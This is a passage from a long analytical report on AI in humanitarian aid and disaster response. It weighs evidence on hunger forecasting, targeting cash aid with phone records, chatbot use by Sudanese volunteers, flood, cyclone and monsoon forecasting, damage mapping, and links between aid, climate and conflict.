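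The World Food Programme's *WFP Releases HungerMap Live* describes a newer version that adds AI-assisted forecasts for 16 of the hungriest countries. Staff in Somalia used the platform in 2026 to identify Burhakaba, a district 180 km north-west of Mogadishu, as an urgent case. WFP then gave food to 48,000 people there and nutrition support to 3,000 women and children, according to allAfrica's *In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families* (2026).

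Simon Renk, who leads WFP's analysis of needs in Somalia, said the agency had known of the danger before malnutrition got worse. But malnourished children were already filling Burhakaba's clinics by August, so WFP might have noticed the district without the tool. A forecast also can't increase the food supply. About 6 million Somalis face crisis levels of hunger, and WFP reaches one in ten of those in need. Moving rations from one district to a hungrier one may save lives, but the first district loses that food.

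### When fighting stops the surveys

*Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (Machefer, Ronco and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 80 countries to test forecasts of whether an area will be in phase 3 ("crisis") or worse on a five-phase hunger scale that ends in famine. Two bodies publish these ratings. Analysts in the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) weigh the evidence together and agree on a phase, while the US-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) relies on its own experts' scenarios.

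The models predicted ratings three months ahead more accurately than assuming the last rating would still apply. But they could not reliably predict phase 4 emergencies or declines into crisis, which agencies most need to foresee, because such cases were too rare to learn from.

High scores for individual countries can also mislead. The main score was average precision, which for random guessing equals the share of ratings that are crises. For Afghanistan, the models scored 0.96 on IPC ratings, but guessing would have scored 0.91 because 91% of those ratings were crises. The models scored only 0.40 on FEWS NET's ratings for Afghanistan, but that was a bigger improvement over guessing, which would have scored 0.29. For Nigeria, the models scored only 0.43, even though there were more than 11,000 test cases.

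The best predictors of a food crisis were poor guides to its causes. Machefer and colleagues' models relied most on the level of food prices, which had no detectable effect on the chance of a crisis three months later. Conflict events were among the weakest predictors, but an unusual rise in them increased the chance of a crisis by 4.9 percentage points using Uppsala's data (95% confidence interval: 3.1 to 6.8) and 1.7 points using ACLED's. This is because high prices mark places that are hungry year after year, while a burst of fighting makes a place hungrier. An agency that relied on the models' main predictors to decide what to fix would probably choose wrongly. The causal estimates are only moderately secure, because unmeasured factors could explain them.

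When the models had no previous rating for an area, their scores fell by at most seven percentage points, which suggests that AI can partly fill a gap in the surveys. But researchers can score a forecast only where somebody later makes an assessment, so the test leaves out places that no assessor can reach because of fighting. Forecasts are likely to be worse there. During a siege, rainfall and crops may be normal while soldiers keep food out of the town. Reports of violence also become rarer when journalists leave, and nobody records the price of bread.

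Governments and donors also cause gaps in the data. Analysts in South Sudan, Somalia, Nigeria and Yemen told researchers at Tufts University that missing data were largely due to insecurity, trouble getting official permission and a lack of money. Money has since become much scarcer. The Center for Global Development's *The Coming Humanitarian Data Drought* (2026) reports that WFP carried out 800,000 interviews in 2025, down from 1.1 million in 2024. Only 18 of its offices monitored hunger in real time, compared with 35 in 2022. All of WFP's data collection costs about $30 million a year, a tiny share of global aid spending.

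The World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026) reports that 18 of the 65 countries and territories in the latest global report on food crises had no usable data on acute hunger. FEWS NET, the U.S. famine alert system, was offline for the first half of 2025. In August 2026, it stopped publishing data on Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen, where 38.1 million people were expected to face a food crisis or worse that year, according to *Statement From Dr. Rajiv J. Shah, President of The Rockefeller Foundation* (2026). NPR's *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down* (2026) reports that FEWS NET then promised to resume publishing in September.

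WFP and Google Research can now forecast household food consumption 30 days ahead with a reported accuracy of 95%. But diets may change little in a month, so repeating the latest figure might be nearly as accurate. Yanyan Liu works on a forecasting model at the International Food Policy Research Institute. In CGIAR's *As famine data dries up, can AI step in*, she presents it more modestly, as a complement to IPC and FEWS NET that can cover places too dangerous to visit. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning for food security* (Anderson, Becker-Reshef and colleagues, 2026), a commentary that Liu and Machefer helped write, recommends using AI selectively and under expert oversight. The people who build these models thus largely agree with those who warn against relying on them alone.

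### Choosing households from phone records

When Covid-19 lockdowns stopped many people in Togo from working, the government had no register of poor households. In April 2020 it launched Novissi, a cash programme. People applied by phone and received about $10 every two weeks as mobile money. At first the programme served informal workers around the capital, whom the government identified from voter records. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, explain how they helped extend it to the rural poor:

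1. A model that recognises signs of wealth in satellite images estimated the wealth of every 2.4 km square in the country. Averaging these estimates identified the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative units.
2. The researchers surveyed a sample of phone subscribers to learn how poor each one was.
3. A second model compared the survey with records from Togo's two phone companies and learned how richer and poorer people's phone use differed.
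4. The model then estimated how poor every other subscriber in the 100 cantons was, and the poorest became eligible. The programme had enough money for 29% of people there.

Suppose an agency can help 300 of the 1,000 households in an area and wants to reach the 300 poorest. If it selects 150 of those, the exclusion error is 50%, and the other 150 places go to households that are less poor. A lottery would include about 90 of the poorest 300, for an exclusion error of 70%, so the agency has reached about 60 more of them than it would have by chance.

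The table shows exclusion errors for the rural programme and for a simulated programme covering all of Togo.

| Method | Rural programme | Simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest occupations first | 59% | 48% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
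| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers (Novissi's original rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Means test using household data | – | 37% |

In rural Togo, phone records were the best available way to find the poorest people. Using them, the government would have identified 141 of every 300, compared with 117 if it had chosen the poorest prefectures. In the national simulation, phone records were barely better than choosing the poorest cantons and much worse than a means test, which estimates living standards from facts such as a household's size and possessions. However, Togo didn't have the data for a means test, and the simulated one was more accurate than a real one would be after a few years.

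Even the best method available to the government missed about half of the poorest people. Many of the misdirected payments still went to poor people, however, because more than half of Togo's population was below the poverty line. The rural figures are also less certain than the national ones, because Aiken and colleagues had to judge who was poor in the rural programme by a formula that captured only about 48% of the variation in consumption.

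Precision also fell by 10–14% when the model or the phone records were 18 months old, removing most of the method's advantage over choosing recipients by area. An agency therefore needs a new survey each time, though a much smaller one than a full register would require.

Later tests suggest that phone records are better at showing who is poor than who is hungry. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions from phone records with surveys in four countries. The correlation with household assets ranged from 0.20 in Afghanistan to 0.59 in Togo, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation with food security was between 0.04 and 0.17, so even the best predictions explained only about 3% of the differences between households. Agencies responding to a famine need to know who is short of food, and a family that has built up assets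 over years can still run out of food in a week.

The Afghan sample consisted of rural households in a single province, which were probably harder to rank because they lived in similar conditions. Extreme poverty is also hard to distinguish from less severe poverty there, since 62% of the Afghan households that did not count as "ultra-poor" were still below the national poverty line, according to *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022).

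*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared phone records, means tests and neighbours' nominations as ways to choose 22,000 of 106,000 households in Bangladesh for payments of $300. Means tests were the most accurate, but phone records became better value as the number of households to screen grew relative to the budget. If each means-test visit cost $5, visiting 100,000 households would cost $500,000, about 8% of the $6.6 million in payments. Visiting a million households to distribute the same total would cost $5 million, or 76%. Aiken and colleagues estimate that phone records would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

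### People whom the phone records miss

Novissi paid people through their phones, so anyone without access to a phone got nothing. The rural error rates don't count these people, because the researchers tested the method on phone subscribers. Suppose 60 of the 300 poorest households in the example have no phone. A method that finds 47% of the other 240 reaches about 113 households, so the exclusion error rises from 53% to 62%. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of such methods, warns that the methods may miss the most marginalised people in places where few own phones.

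People who have just fled their homes often have phones, but most of their phone records date from before they fled. A shopkeeper who lost everything yesterday still has a shopkeeper's phone history. Location data are more useful here. During a sudden emergency in 2025, WFP and the non-profit Flowminder used data from a phone network to locate 70,000 newly displaced people, who then received emergency rations.

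People whom the model wrongly rejects have little basis for an appeal. Anyone can check whether they live in an eligible canton, but the models in the four-country study drew on about 2,000 measures of phone use, and no local official could explain which of these led to a rejection. A telephone hotline can correct a misspelled name, but it can't establish that a caller is poor, and people without phones can't call it.

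An appeal is useful only if someone can visit the household and overrule the model. If all 700 households that receive nothing in the example appeal, the agency has to make most of the visits it adopted the model to avoid. A cheaper option would be to reserve some of the 300 places for people nominated by a local committee, though committees also favour some people over others.

### Getting supplies through

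The World Food Programme (WFP) plans to test a remote-controlled truck in Uganda in 2028. The truck is a version of the Sherp, a vehicle that WFP drivers already use in Sudan, South Sudan and Uganda. WFP asked the German Aerospace Centre to help develop it after losing many drivers. According to Geo News, the driver would sit in a shipping container in a safe area and take over for the last and most dangerous part of the journey.

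Remote driving could save drivers' lives and let trucks reach places where WFP will no longer send anyone. It would not solve the problem of a siege, because soldiers can stop a remotely driven truck as easily as any other, and nobody is on board to negotiate with them.

Small drones can fly over a roadblock, and they have carried blood to hospitals in Rwanda since 2016. But Rwanda is at peace, and each drone carries less than 2 kg. The 48,000 people WFP fed in Burhakaba would need 24 tonnes of food a day at half a kilogram each, which would take at least 12,000 flights.

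### Chatbots in Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms

Most volunteers in Sudan have no system like HungerMap, but many have a chatbot. Ali and colleagues surveyed 89 volunteers in the Emergency Response Rooms, 49 of whom used generative AI in their work. In August and September 2026, the researchers also interviewed nine users and six non-users. Their main finding is that AI was most useful where its output was hardest to check. Volunteers turned to a chatbot because fighting had put a doctor or engineer out of reach, so nobody qualified could catch its mistakes.

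A volunteer in Khartoum said that if a girl has a seizure and taking her to a doctor would put her life at risk, you have to turn to AI. The volunteer had also used chatbots to think of activities for children frightened by gunfire. Asking a chatbot about a seizure is much riskier than asking it for games, because bad advice could kill the child.

About 65% of those surveyed agreed that generative AI could be useful in fast-moving work, but only 42% agreed that its information was usually accurate, and 71% said its output usually needed checking. One volunteer who used it to plan projects warned that prices and exchange rates could change within a week, so the AI's cost estimates were only a starting point. Another used it to organise proposals but never to decide what a community needed, because the local volunteers already knew.

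Because armed men searched phones, carrying one could be dangerous however accurate the chatbot was. One relief worker near the front line used to hide his phone or leave it at a hospital, and was thankful that he didn't have it when armed men arrested him.

Half of the respondents worried about exposing sensitive information. A volunteer who ran services for women kept lists of recipients in online storage but refused to give them to a chatbot. Another respondent had AI draft project descriptions, then added names and budgets by hand. Three others said they followed similar rules but described work that seemed to involve uploading names, numbers or original records, so intending to protect people's information may not be enough.

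Some volunteers also shared the work of using AI by borrowing a colleague's account or passing tasks to someone with a better connection. The person who typed the question was not always the one who could judge the answer. One user thought people should learn to do a task themselves before using AI for it, because otherwise, "instead of it being your assistant, you become its assistant." Some avoided AI for reasons other than a lack of access or skills. One room saw no need for a chatbot because it already had a specialist who handled its data and reports.

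The interviews are good evidence of how these volunteers use AI, but not of whether it helps the people they serve. All but one of the volunteers declined to show their screens, for security and privacy reasons, so the researchers could not check the chatbots' advice or its results. Most participants needed a device and a connection to take part, which probably left out people in the most dangerous places. Ali and colleagues recommend that coordinators agree in advance which tasks need a qualified person's approval. If nobody qualified is available in an emergency, Ali and colleagues would allow a chatbot's suggestion as provisional help, but not as the only basis for a serious decision.

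### Whether aid makes violence more or less likely

If AI gets more food to the right people, it could reduce violence, since hungry young men are easier to recruit and families with enough to eat have less reason to raid their neighbours. But fighters can also steal food or tax it, and rebels may attack a programme that makes the government popular. Researchers have found evidence of both effects.

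The best-known evidence that food aid fuels war comes from the economists Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian (2014). Donors often send aid to places already at war, so a simple comparison can't show which caused which. Nunn and Qian therefore used American wheat harvests, because the United States gives away more wheat after a good harvest, whatever is happening in the countries that receive it. In their analysis, food aid increased civil conflict between 1971 and 2006, mainly by making existing wars last longer.

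Paul Christian and Christopher Barrett later showed that this method could produce a false result. American wheat production and civil war both happened to rise and then fall over those decades. When Christian and Barrett replaced wheat production with global audio cassette sales, which followed a similar path, they got a similar result. The original finding may still be true, but the wheat harvests are weak evidence for it.

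Comparisons within one country are more convincing. In the Philippines, a village development programme accepted only the poorest quarter of municipalities in each participating province. Benjamin Crost, Joseph Felter and Patrick Johnston compared municipalities just below the cut-off with those just above it, and found that qualifying for the programme led to more deaths from fighting. The increase came mostly in the programme's early stages, which suggests that insurgents were trying to stop it before it could weaken their support.

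The same three researchers found the opposite effect when they studied a trial that gave cash to poor Filipino families in randomly chosen villages. Violence and the insurgents' influence both fell in those villages. Insurgents can stop a building project by attacking a road crew, but payments that go directly to thousands of families are much harder to stop.

Cash does not always have this effect. Patrick Premand and Dominic Rohner (2024) studied a government cash programme in Niger that chose among nearly 4,000 villages by lottery. The payments did not reduce conflict and may have briefly increased it, largely through attacks by foreign armed groups such as Boko Haram. In Lebanon, which was much more secure, Christian Lehmann and Daniel Masterson (2020) found that cash for Syrian refugees did not provoke violence against them and may have reduced it. The refugees spent money in local shops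 and shared some of what they had with their neighbours.

Christoph Zürcher's 2017 review of 19 studies of aid in conflict zones found that aid was more likely to increase violence than to reduce it, and that it reduced violence only in areas that were already fairly secure. Much of the disagreement between studies therefore reflects differences between places and programmes. Aid seems most dangerous where armed groups are strong enough to attack it, can profit by stealing it or stand to lose supporters if it succeeds. Results from a government's development project may also have little bearing on emergency food from a neutral charity.

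None of these studies tested whether choosing recipients more accurately affects violence, but mistakes may cause trouble. In Indonesia, Lisa Cameron and Manisha Shah (2014) found that crime rose and people took less part in community groups where a large cash programme had chosen its recipients badly. In the earlier example, 150 of the poorest households get nothing while 150 less-poor neighbours are paid. Everyone can see who gets paid, but nobody can explain how the model chose. The resentment could be worse if one ethnic group's area has better phone coverage, because the errors would then look like favouritism.

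Even accurate choices can cause anger when there isn't enough aid for everyone. In 2025, as its funding fell, WFP sorted refugees at Kakuma camp in Kenya by need and stopped feeding those it judged better able to cope. Protests followed, and some turned violent. A better model might have sorted people more fairly, but WFP would still have had to cut rations.

Sudden aid cuts may also start wars. Richard Nielsen and colleagues (2011) studied aid to developing countries between 1981 and 2005 and found that armed conflict was more likely to begin after a severe drop in aid. They explain this as an example of Fearon's commitment problem: a government that loses aid has less to spend on soldiers and on keeping rivals content, and rebels doubt it would honour concessions once the aid returned.

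Humanitarian funding fell by about 45% in 2025, and the number of state-based conflicts reached a record high. That is weak evidence that the cuts caused fighting, because the deadliest wars had begun earlier. A much more informative study would compare districts that relied heavily on American aid with similar districts that did not, and measure how violence changed in each group after the United States froze most of that aid in January 2025. The freeze took effect almost everywhere at once, so local violence did not determine its timing. But many aid workers and survey staff lost their jobs because of the cuts, so violence may have gone unrecorded in the districts that lost the most aid.

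## Disaster warning, recovery and climate resilience

Aid usually arrives after a disaster, but in July 2020 some reached villages along the Jamuna, a huge river in Bangladesh, before the water peaked. A European forecasting system and Bangladesh's flood centre had predicted a severe flood, and the UN's emergency fund released $5.2 million under a plan that everyone involved had agreed in advance. The World Food Programme (WFP) sent about $53 by mobile phone to each of 23,434 households. The flood eventually covered at least a quarter of the country.

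Those forecasts came from conventional models, which calculate how rain runs off the land. AI can now help at each stage of such a disaster, from predicting how far the river will rise to mapping the damage and advising farmers on the next season.

### Rivers without gauges

A gauge measures a river's height or flow, and engineers use years of readings to tune a conventional model to that river. Few rivers in poorer countries have a gauge with a long public record. In 2024, Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google published a way round this in *Nature*:

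1. Collect daily flow records from thousands of rivers that do have gauges.
2. Match each day's flow with the recent weather over the land that drains into the river, and with fixed features such as slope, soil and size.
3. Train one neural network on all the rivers together. It learns, for example, that heavy rain on steep, wet ground raises a river quickly.
4. For a river without a gauge, enter its own weather and features. The network applies what it learned from similar rivers.
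5. Add the rainfall forecast for the coming week, and issue a warning if the predicted flow passes a dangerous level.

Nearing and colleagues tested the network on gauges they had left out of its training. Its forecasts of extreme floods five days ahead were about as reliable as, or more reliable than, same-day estimates from GloFAS, the European system used in Bangladesh.

Newer models have improved on this only slightly. In *RiverFormer*, Ozer, Papp and colleagues (2026) scored forecasts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the river's average flow. Their model's median score was 0.59, compared with 0.56 for Google's 2024 forecasts, a gap small enough to be due to chance. They also tested the model on the same rivers they trained it on, and 738 of the 1,033 were in North America. Conventional models remain competitive where gauges exist. On another common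 scale, *AIFL* (2026) reports 0.66 for its AI model and 0.70 for GloFAS, though engineers had tuned GloFAS to the rivers it was scored on, and its score is based on past weather instead of forecasts.

*Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) describes a test closer to the situation in poorer countries. The researchers split 480 gauging stations into two halves, trained a model on each half and tested it on the other. The median score was 0.60 on the scale that *AIFL* used. For detecting floods, however, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.20. A model would get that score if it caught one in five floods and one in five of its alarms were correct. The average includes floods as rare as one in 500 years, so the model probably does better on ordinary floods. Still, it predicts a river's usual rise and fall much better than it detects floods.

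### Rain and cyclones in the tropics

A river forecast several days ahead depends heavily on the rainfall forecast. Conventional weather models solve physical equations for millions of boxes of air, which takes a supercomputer. AI weather models are instead trained on decades of past weather data to predict how the atmosphere will change. They can produce a ten-day forecast in minutes on a single chip, according to The Rockefeller Foundation's *New Report Warns AI Could Close a 70-Year Gap in Weather Forecasting* (2026). A weather agency that can't afford a supercomputer can therefore run an AI model.

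In Africa, the gain in accuracy is modest. *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (Nath, Sow and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models with the leading European physical model, after correcting each model's systematic errors in the same way. The AI models' rainfall forecasts were about 5% better at the median. They did better in wet regions and worse in dry highlands, where the physical model's finer grid captures the effect of mountains on rain. The comparison may slightly overstate the AI models' advantage, because some of the test years overlap with data used to adjust them.

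The AI models work on a grid of about 25 km, which is too coarse to represent the thunderstorms that bring much of Africa's rain. They are also trained on reconstructions of past weather that are unreliable over Africa, where rain gauges are sparse and becoming sparser. Cheap computing therefore can't make up for missing observations. An agency that can't afford both computing and gauge repairs might do better to repair its gauges, because it can download forecasts produced elsewhere but must measure local rainfall itself.

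Progress on tropical cyclones is much greater. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) announced a model whose three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI forecasts of storm paths in 2023 and 2024 gained 27 hours of lead time, or 100 km in accuracy, over the European physical model. The European model had taken a decade to improve by 22 hours.

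Most AI models still underestimate how strong a cyclone will become, as Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*. DeepMind reduced this problem by training its model jointly on both global weather data and the records of nearly 5,000 past storms. The records give each storm's actual wind speed, which the coarse weather data blur.

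Alet and colleagues found no clear difference in the size of the improvement between oceans, which is encouraging for countries around the Indian Ocean. However, a referee for *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* noted that storm records are less reliable outside the waters that American forecasters cover, and that rainfall forecasting still needs work. Rain can be the deadliest part of a storm. In October 2025, the model helped forecasters predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica. The eye never reached Haiti, but the storm's rain made a river overflow at Petit-Goâve, killing at least 20 people.

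DeepMind has released the model for anyone to use. An extra day of warning saves lives only if people have somewhere safe to go. In Bangladesh, a cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in 1970, while Cyclone Sidr, a storm of similar or greater strength, killed about 3,400 in 2007. Forecasts had improved by then, but the country had also built thousands of shelters and trained tens of thousands of volunteers to take warnings door to door.

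### Cash before the flood

Ashley Pople and colleagues (2021) estimated the effect of the early Jamuna payments by comparing households that received them with similar households that missed out, mostly for administrative reasons. Recipients were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood. Three months later, they were still eating better, had lost fewer assets and had borrowed less on costly terms. The payments were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how easily officials could reach them.

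Both groups lived through the same flood and could hear the same public warnings, so the difference between them mainly shows the effect of the money. The same $53 might have helped nearly as much a week later. Testing that requires a trial in which everyone is paid, but at different times. Bedru Balana and colleagues (2023) ran one in north-east Nigeria, where some households received cash before the floods peaked and others afterwards. Those paid early took more steps to protect themselves and invested more in productive assets, which suggests that the timing of the payment also matters.

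Warnings can also help people who aren't given money. In the Indian state of Bihar, Maulik Jagnani and Rohini Pande tested using local volunteers to spread Google's AI flood alerts. Households in villages randomly assigned volunteers were about 50% more likely to hear of a flood before the water arrived, and spent about 30% less on medical care afterwards. But the forecast was the same everywhere, so the trial measured the benefit of the volunteers more than that of the forecast.

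None of these studies compared an AI forecast with an older one, so the benefit of better accuracy has to be estimated. If half of all alarms are false, an agency that pays $53 per household spends $106 for each household that is later flooded. Raising the share of correct alarms from 50% to 75% would cut that to about $71. But money sent on a false alarm still goes to poor families who can use it. Accuracy matters much more for evacuations, because people who have left their homes and animals for nothing may ignore the next warning.

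*The Long Road to Acting Ahead* (Jaime, Tozier de la Poterie et al., 2026) reviews the wider evidence and concludes that early aid can improve food security and protect livelihoods, but that programmes struggle in places with armed conflict or little data. In a war zone, the river may have no gauge, the phone network may be down and the local authorities may be fighting each other. Forecasters warned of extreme rain days before Storm Daniel reached Libya in September 2023, but the country had rival governments, and officials gave residents conflicting instructions about whether to leave. Two neglected dams above Derna burst, and thousands of people drowned.

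### Mapping the damage

After a flood, aid agencies need to know which buildings are damaged. The World Food Programme's SKAI compares satellite images from before and after a disaster. Analysts label a small share of the buildings as damaged or undamaged, and a model learns from these examples to classify the rest. The 2022 floods in Pakistan damaged or destroyed more than two million homes. Checking that many by eye, at 30 seconds each, would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

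In one of the better field checks of this kind of tool, Caleb Robinson and colleagues at Microsoft used a model to map damage from a 2023 tornado in the US state of Mississippi, then compared the results with the Red Cross's ground inspections. The model's precision was 86% and its recall 80%, and each satellite image took less than two hours to process. It would probably do worse after a flood, because missing roofs are visible from above after a tornado, but a flood may destroy everything inside a house and leave the roof intact. Monsoon clouds also block ordinary satellite cameras. Radar works through clouds, but it is better at showing where the water is than how it has damaged buildings.

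Even the human labels are unreliable. Thomas Manzini and colleagues (2025) compared the damage labels that people gave 15,814 buildings using both drone and satellite pictures after three American hurricanes. The two labels disagreed for 29% of the buildings, and people reported less damage when using satellite pictures. A model trained on satellite labels could therefore match its test labels perfectly and still miss many damaged homes. An agency can correct its count of damaged buildings by inspecting a random sample on the ground, which costs far less than visiting every house.

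The UN Development Programme uses a tool called RAPIDA to decide which areas should come first in recovery, and applied it in Venezuela and Madagascar in 2026. Cyclone Gezani killed at least 63 people in Madagascar and Mozambique that year, according to The Watchers (2026). Ali and colleagues give no accuracy figures for RAPIDA. A fast, rough map is good enough for choosing which district to visit first, but not for deciding whether a particular family gets money for a new house.

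Rebuilding also requires money and clear land ownership, which a satellite damage map cannot provide. Pakistan needed at least $16 billion to rebuild after the 2022 floods, and donors pledged about $9 billion, mostly as loans. In Sindh, the worst-hit province, many families had lived for years on plots they did not legally own. Surveyors for the provincial rebuilding programme could have started with a satellite map, but they still had to visit, talk to neighbours, verify the damage and arrange land titles, many of them for women.

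### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Recovery also depends on the next harvest. Many Indian farmers plant when the monsoon arrives, and those who plant after an early shower may lose their seed if a long dry spell follows. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly forecasts of when continuous rain would begin in their area. The forecasts extended up to four weeks ahead, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*.

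*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026) describes how researchers first compared six AI weather models on this task and chose two. But the AI models alone were not good enough. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that a forecast should improve on what a farmer already knows, including whether the rain has started. In one area, a forecast based only on past dates gave a 9% chance that the monsoon would begin in the week after 26 June. If the rain had not yet come by then, the true chance was about 42%, and a farmer watching the sky would have a rough sense of this.

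At longer range, the AI models did not reliably beat such common-sense forecasts, so the team combined them with a statistical model of past monsoons, giving the AI more weight for the coming week and less for later ones. The combined forecast's errors were about 15% smaller than those of the statistical model alone at one week ahead. It remained more accurate up to four weeks ahead, though by a shrinking margin. It also correctly predicted the unusual dry pause of 2025.

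The farmers received probabilities rather than instructions. A farmer with irrigation may accept a 30% chance of a false start, while one with no other income may decide to wait. In phone surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, between 31% and 52% of farmers said they had changed their sowing dates, land preparation, crops or other inputs, according to Agri Times' *Government pilots AI based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing*. The excerpted results include no comparison group, and many farmers would have changed their plans anyway in such an unusual season.

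Aitken and colleagues argue for measuring whether forecasts change farmers' decisions, because results from a single harvest can be misleading. A farmer who buys drought-resistant seed may harvest less in a wet year but still have made a sensible choice. This argument holds only if farmers understand the forecast and its probabilities are accurate. A donor would also want to know whether farmers are better off after several seasons.

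The best evidence on income comes from an earlier experiment in 250 villages in Telangana. Farmers in randomly chosen villages received a forecast of the monsoon's arrival about a month ahead. Those who learned that it would come later than they had expected planted less land and spent less, while those who learned that it would come earlier spent more. The University of Chicago describes substantial savings and avoided losses, and EPIC India, part of the same university, reports that according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, the forecasts saved some farmers up to $560 net. The average farmer may have gained much less.

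The forecast in the experiment came from a statistical method developed at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research before modern AI weather models were in common use. News reports such as *How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* (Kulkarni, 2026) nevertheless attribute these savings to AI. The result shows that a good early forecast is worth having, whether or not it comes from AI.

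In May 2026, India's weather agency launched its own AI monsoon model, as Mukherjee (2026) reports in *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*. The agency had predicted that the monsoon would reach the southern state of Kerala by 26 May, five days early, but it came late and the June rains were erratic. *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) attributes farmers' difficulty in deciding when to sow partly to weak local advice. The date the monsoon reaches Kerala is also a poor guide to when rain will start elsewhere in India, which is why the 2025 programme made local forecasts.

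Donors are expanding AI forecasting for farmers. OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* (2026) announced $60 million to bring weather and crop disease forecasts to 100 million farmers over three years, or 60 cents per farmer. Farmers' gains would cover that cost even if only one in 100 gained $60 and the rest gained nothing.

### Better seeds and AI's use of electricity

Flood-tolerant seeds might prevent crop losses that forecasts can't. Indian farmers now grow a rice called Swarna-Sub1 that survives about two weeks of flooding. Breeders made it by using DNA markers to move a single gene into a popular variety. Drought resistance is harder to breed because it depends on many genes with small effects, but statistical models and AI can help. Breeders train a model on the DNA and harvests of existing plants, then use it to predict a seedling's harvest from its DNA alone.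 This lets them choose parents without waiting for a field trial.

Crop breeders make faster progress when they choose parents more accurately and when each generation takes less time. If field trials have an accuracy of 0.8 and take five years, while predictions from DNA have an accuracy of 0.5 and take two, then dividing accuracy by years gives 0.16 for field trials and 0.25 for DNA predictions. Breeding with DNA predictions is therefore more than 50% faster, even though each choice is less accurate. In trials in Africa, Yoseph Beyene and colleagues (2015) found that maize bred using DNA predictions yielded 7.3% more under drought than conventionally bred maize. They used fairly simple statistics, and newer AI may do better. But somebody still has to multiply the seed, sell it at a price farmers can afford and persuade them to try it, which often takes longer than the breeding.

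AI also uses electricity, and generating that electricity often adds to the warming that makes floods and droughts worse. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected in 2025 that this would more than double by 2030. Data centres use much of this electricity for purposes other than AI, but AI accounts for a large part of the growth.

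Weather forecasting accounts for a tiny share of AI's energy use. DeepMind's largest cyclone forecast consists of about 1,000 runs, each of which takes one chip about a minute. If a chip and its cooling draw one kilowatt, the forecast uses about 17 kilowatt-hours. Four forecasts a day would use 68 kilowatt-hours, a little more than two American homes use in a day. Training the model takes more energy, but developers do that far less often. An aid agency that gave up AI flood warnings to save energy would save almost none. AI's harm to the climate comes from the industry as a whole, and depends mainly on how many data centres companies build and what powers them.

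### Whether resilience prevents fighting

Drought and heat could lead to violence in several ways. A farmer whose crop has failed has less to lose by joining an armed group. Herders looking for grass may take their animals onto other people's land. A government that depends on farm exports collects less tax and may not be able to pay its soldiers.

In 2013, Solomon Hsiang, Marshall Burke and Edward Miguel combined the results of 60 studies. They found that conflict between groups rose by a median of 14% when temperature or rainfall shifted one standard deviation from normal, towards more heat or more extreme rain. Roughly one year in six is at least one standard deviation hotter than average.

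Halvard Buhaug and 25 colleagues objected in 2014 that the analysis by Hsiang and his colleagues had left out relevant studies and averaged together outcomes as different as riots, civil wars and the collapse of ancient empires. They found no consistent effect of climate in a broader set of results for modern civil conflict. Hsiang and his colleagues defended their choices. Researchers also tend to study places that already have wars. Courtland Adams and colleagues (2018) warned that this makes the link between climate and conflict look stronger and more general than it is, because few people study the dry regions that stay peaceful.

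Katharine Mach and colleagues (2019) interviewed 11 experts who had disagreed about how climate affects armed conflict. The experts' estimates of the share of conflict risk that climate had influenced over the past century ranged from 3% to 20%. They agreed that poverty, weak government, inequality between groups and recent war mattered more than climate, and that further warming would increase the risk. This is probably the fairest summary of the evidence, though it reports expert judgment, not new measurements.

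Even if the larger estimate is right, resilience programmes could prevent only a limited amount of armed conflict. Suppose a district has a 10% chance of armed conflict in a normal year. A 14% increase would raise that to 11.4% in a hot year. A programme that removed half of the increase would lower the risk to 10.7%, preventing seven conflicts per 1,000 districts in that year. That would be a worthwhile added benefit of a programme already justified by keeping people fed, but a weak reason to start one.

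Two programmes that give rural households money or paid work appear to have reduced conflict linked to poor rains. In northern Kenya, an insurance scheme pays herders when satellite measurements show that the pasture is dying, early enough for them to buy fodder. Kai Gehring and Paul Schaudt compared areas that joined the scheme at different times and found that it strongly reduced the conflict that droughts would otherwise have caused. In India, a law guaranteed every rural household 100 days of paid work a year. Before the law, violence by Maoist rebels tended to rise after a poor monsoon. Thiemo Fetzer found that this link largely disappeared once the guarantee was in place.

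In India, however, Gaurav Khanna and Laura Zimmermann found that violence rose at first in districts that received the programme, probably because villagers who now had a reason to support the government gave the police more information about the rebels. Neither study was a randomised trial, so other changes in the same places could explain some of the results.

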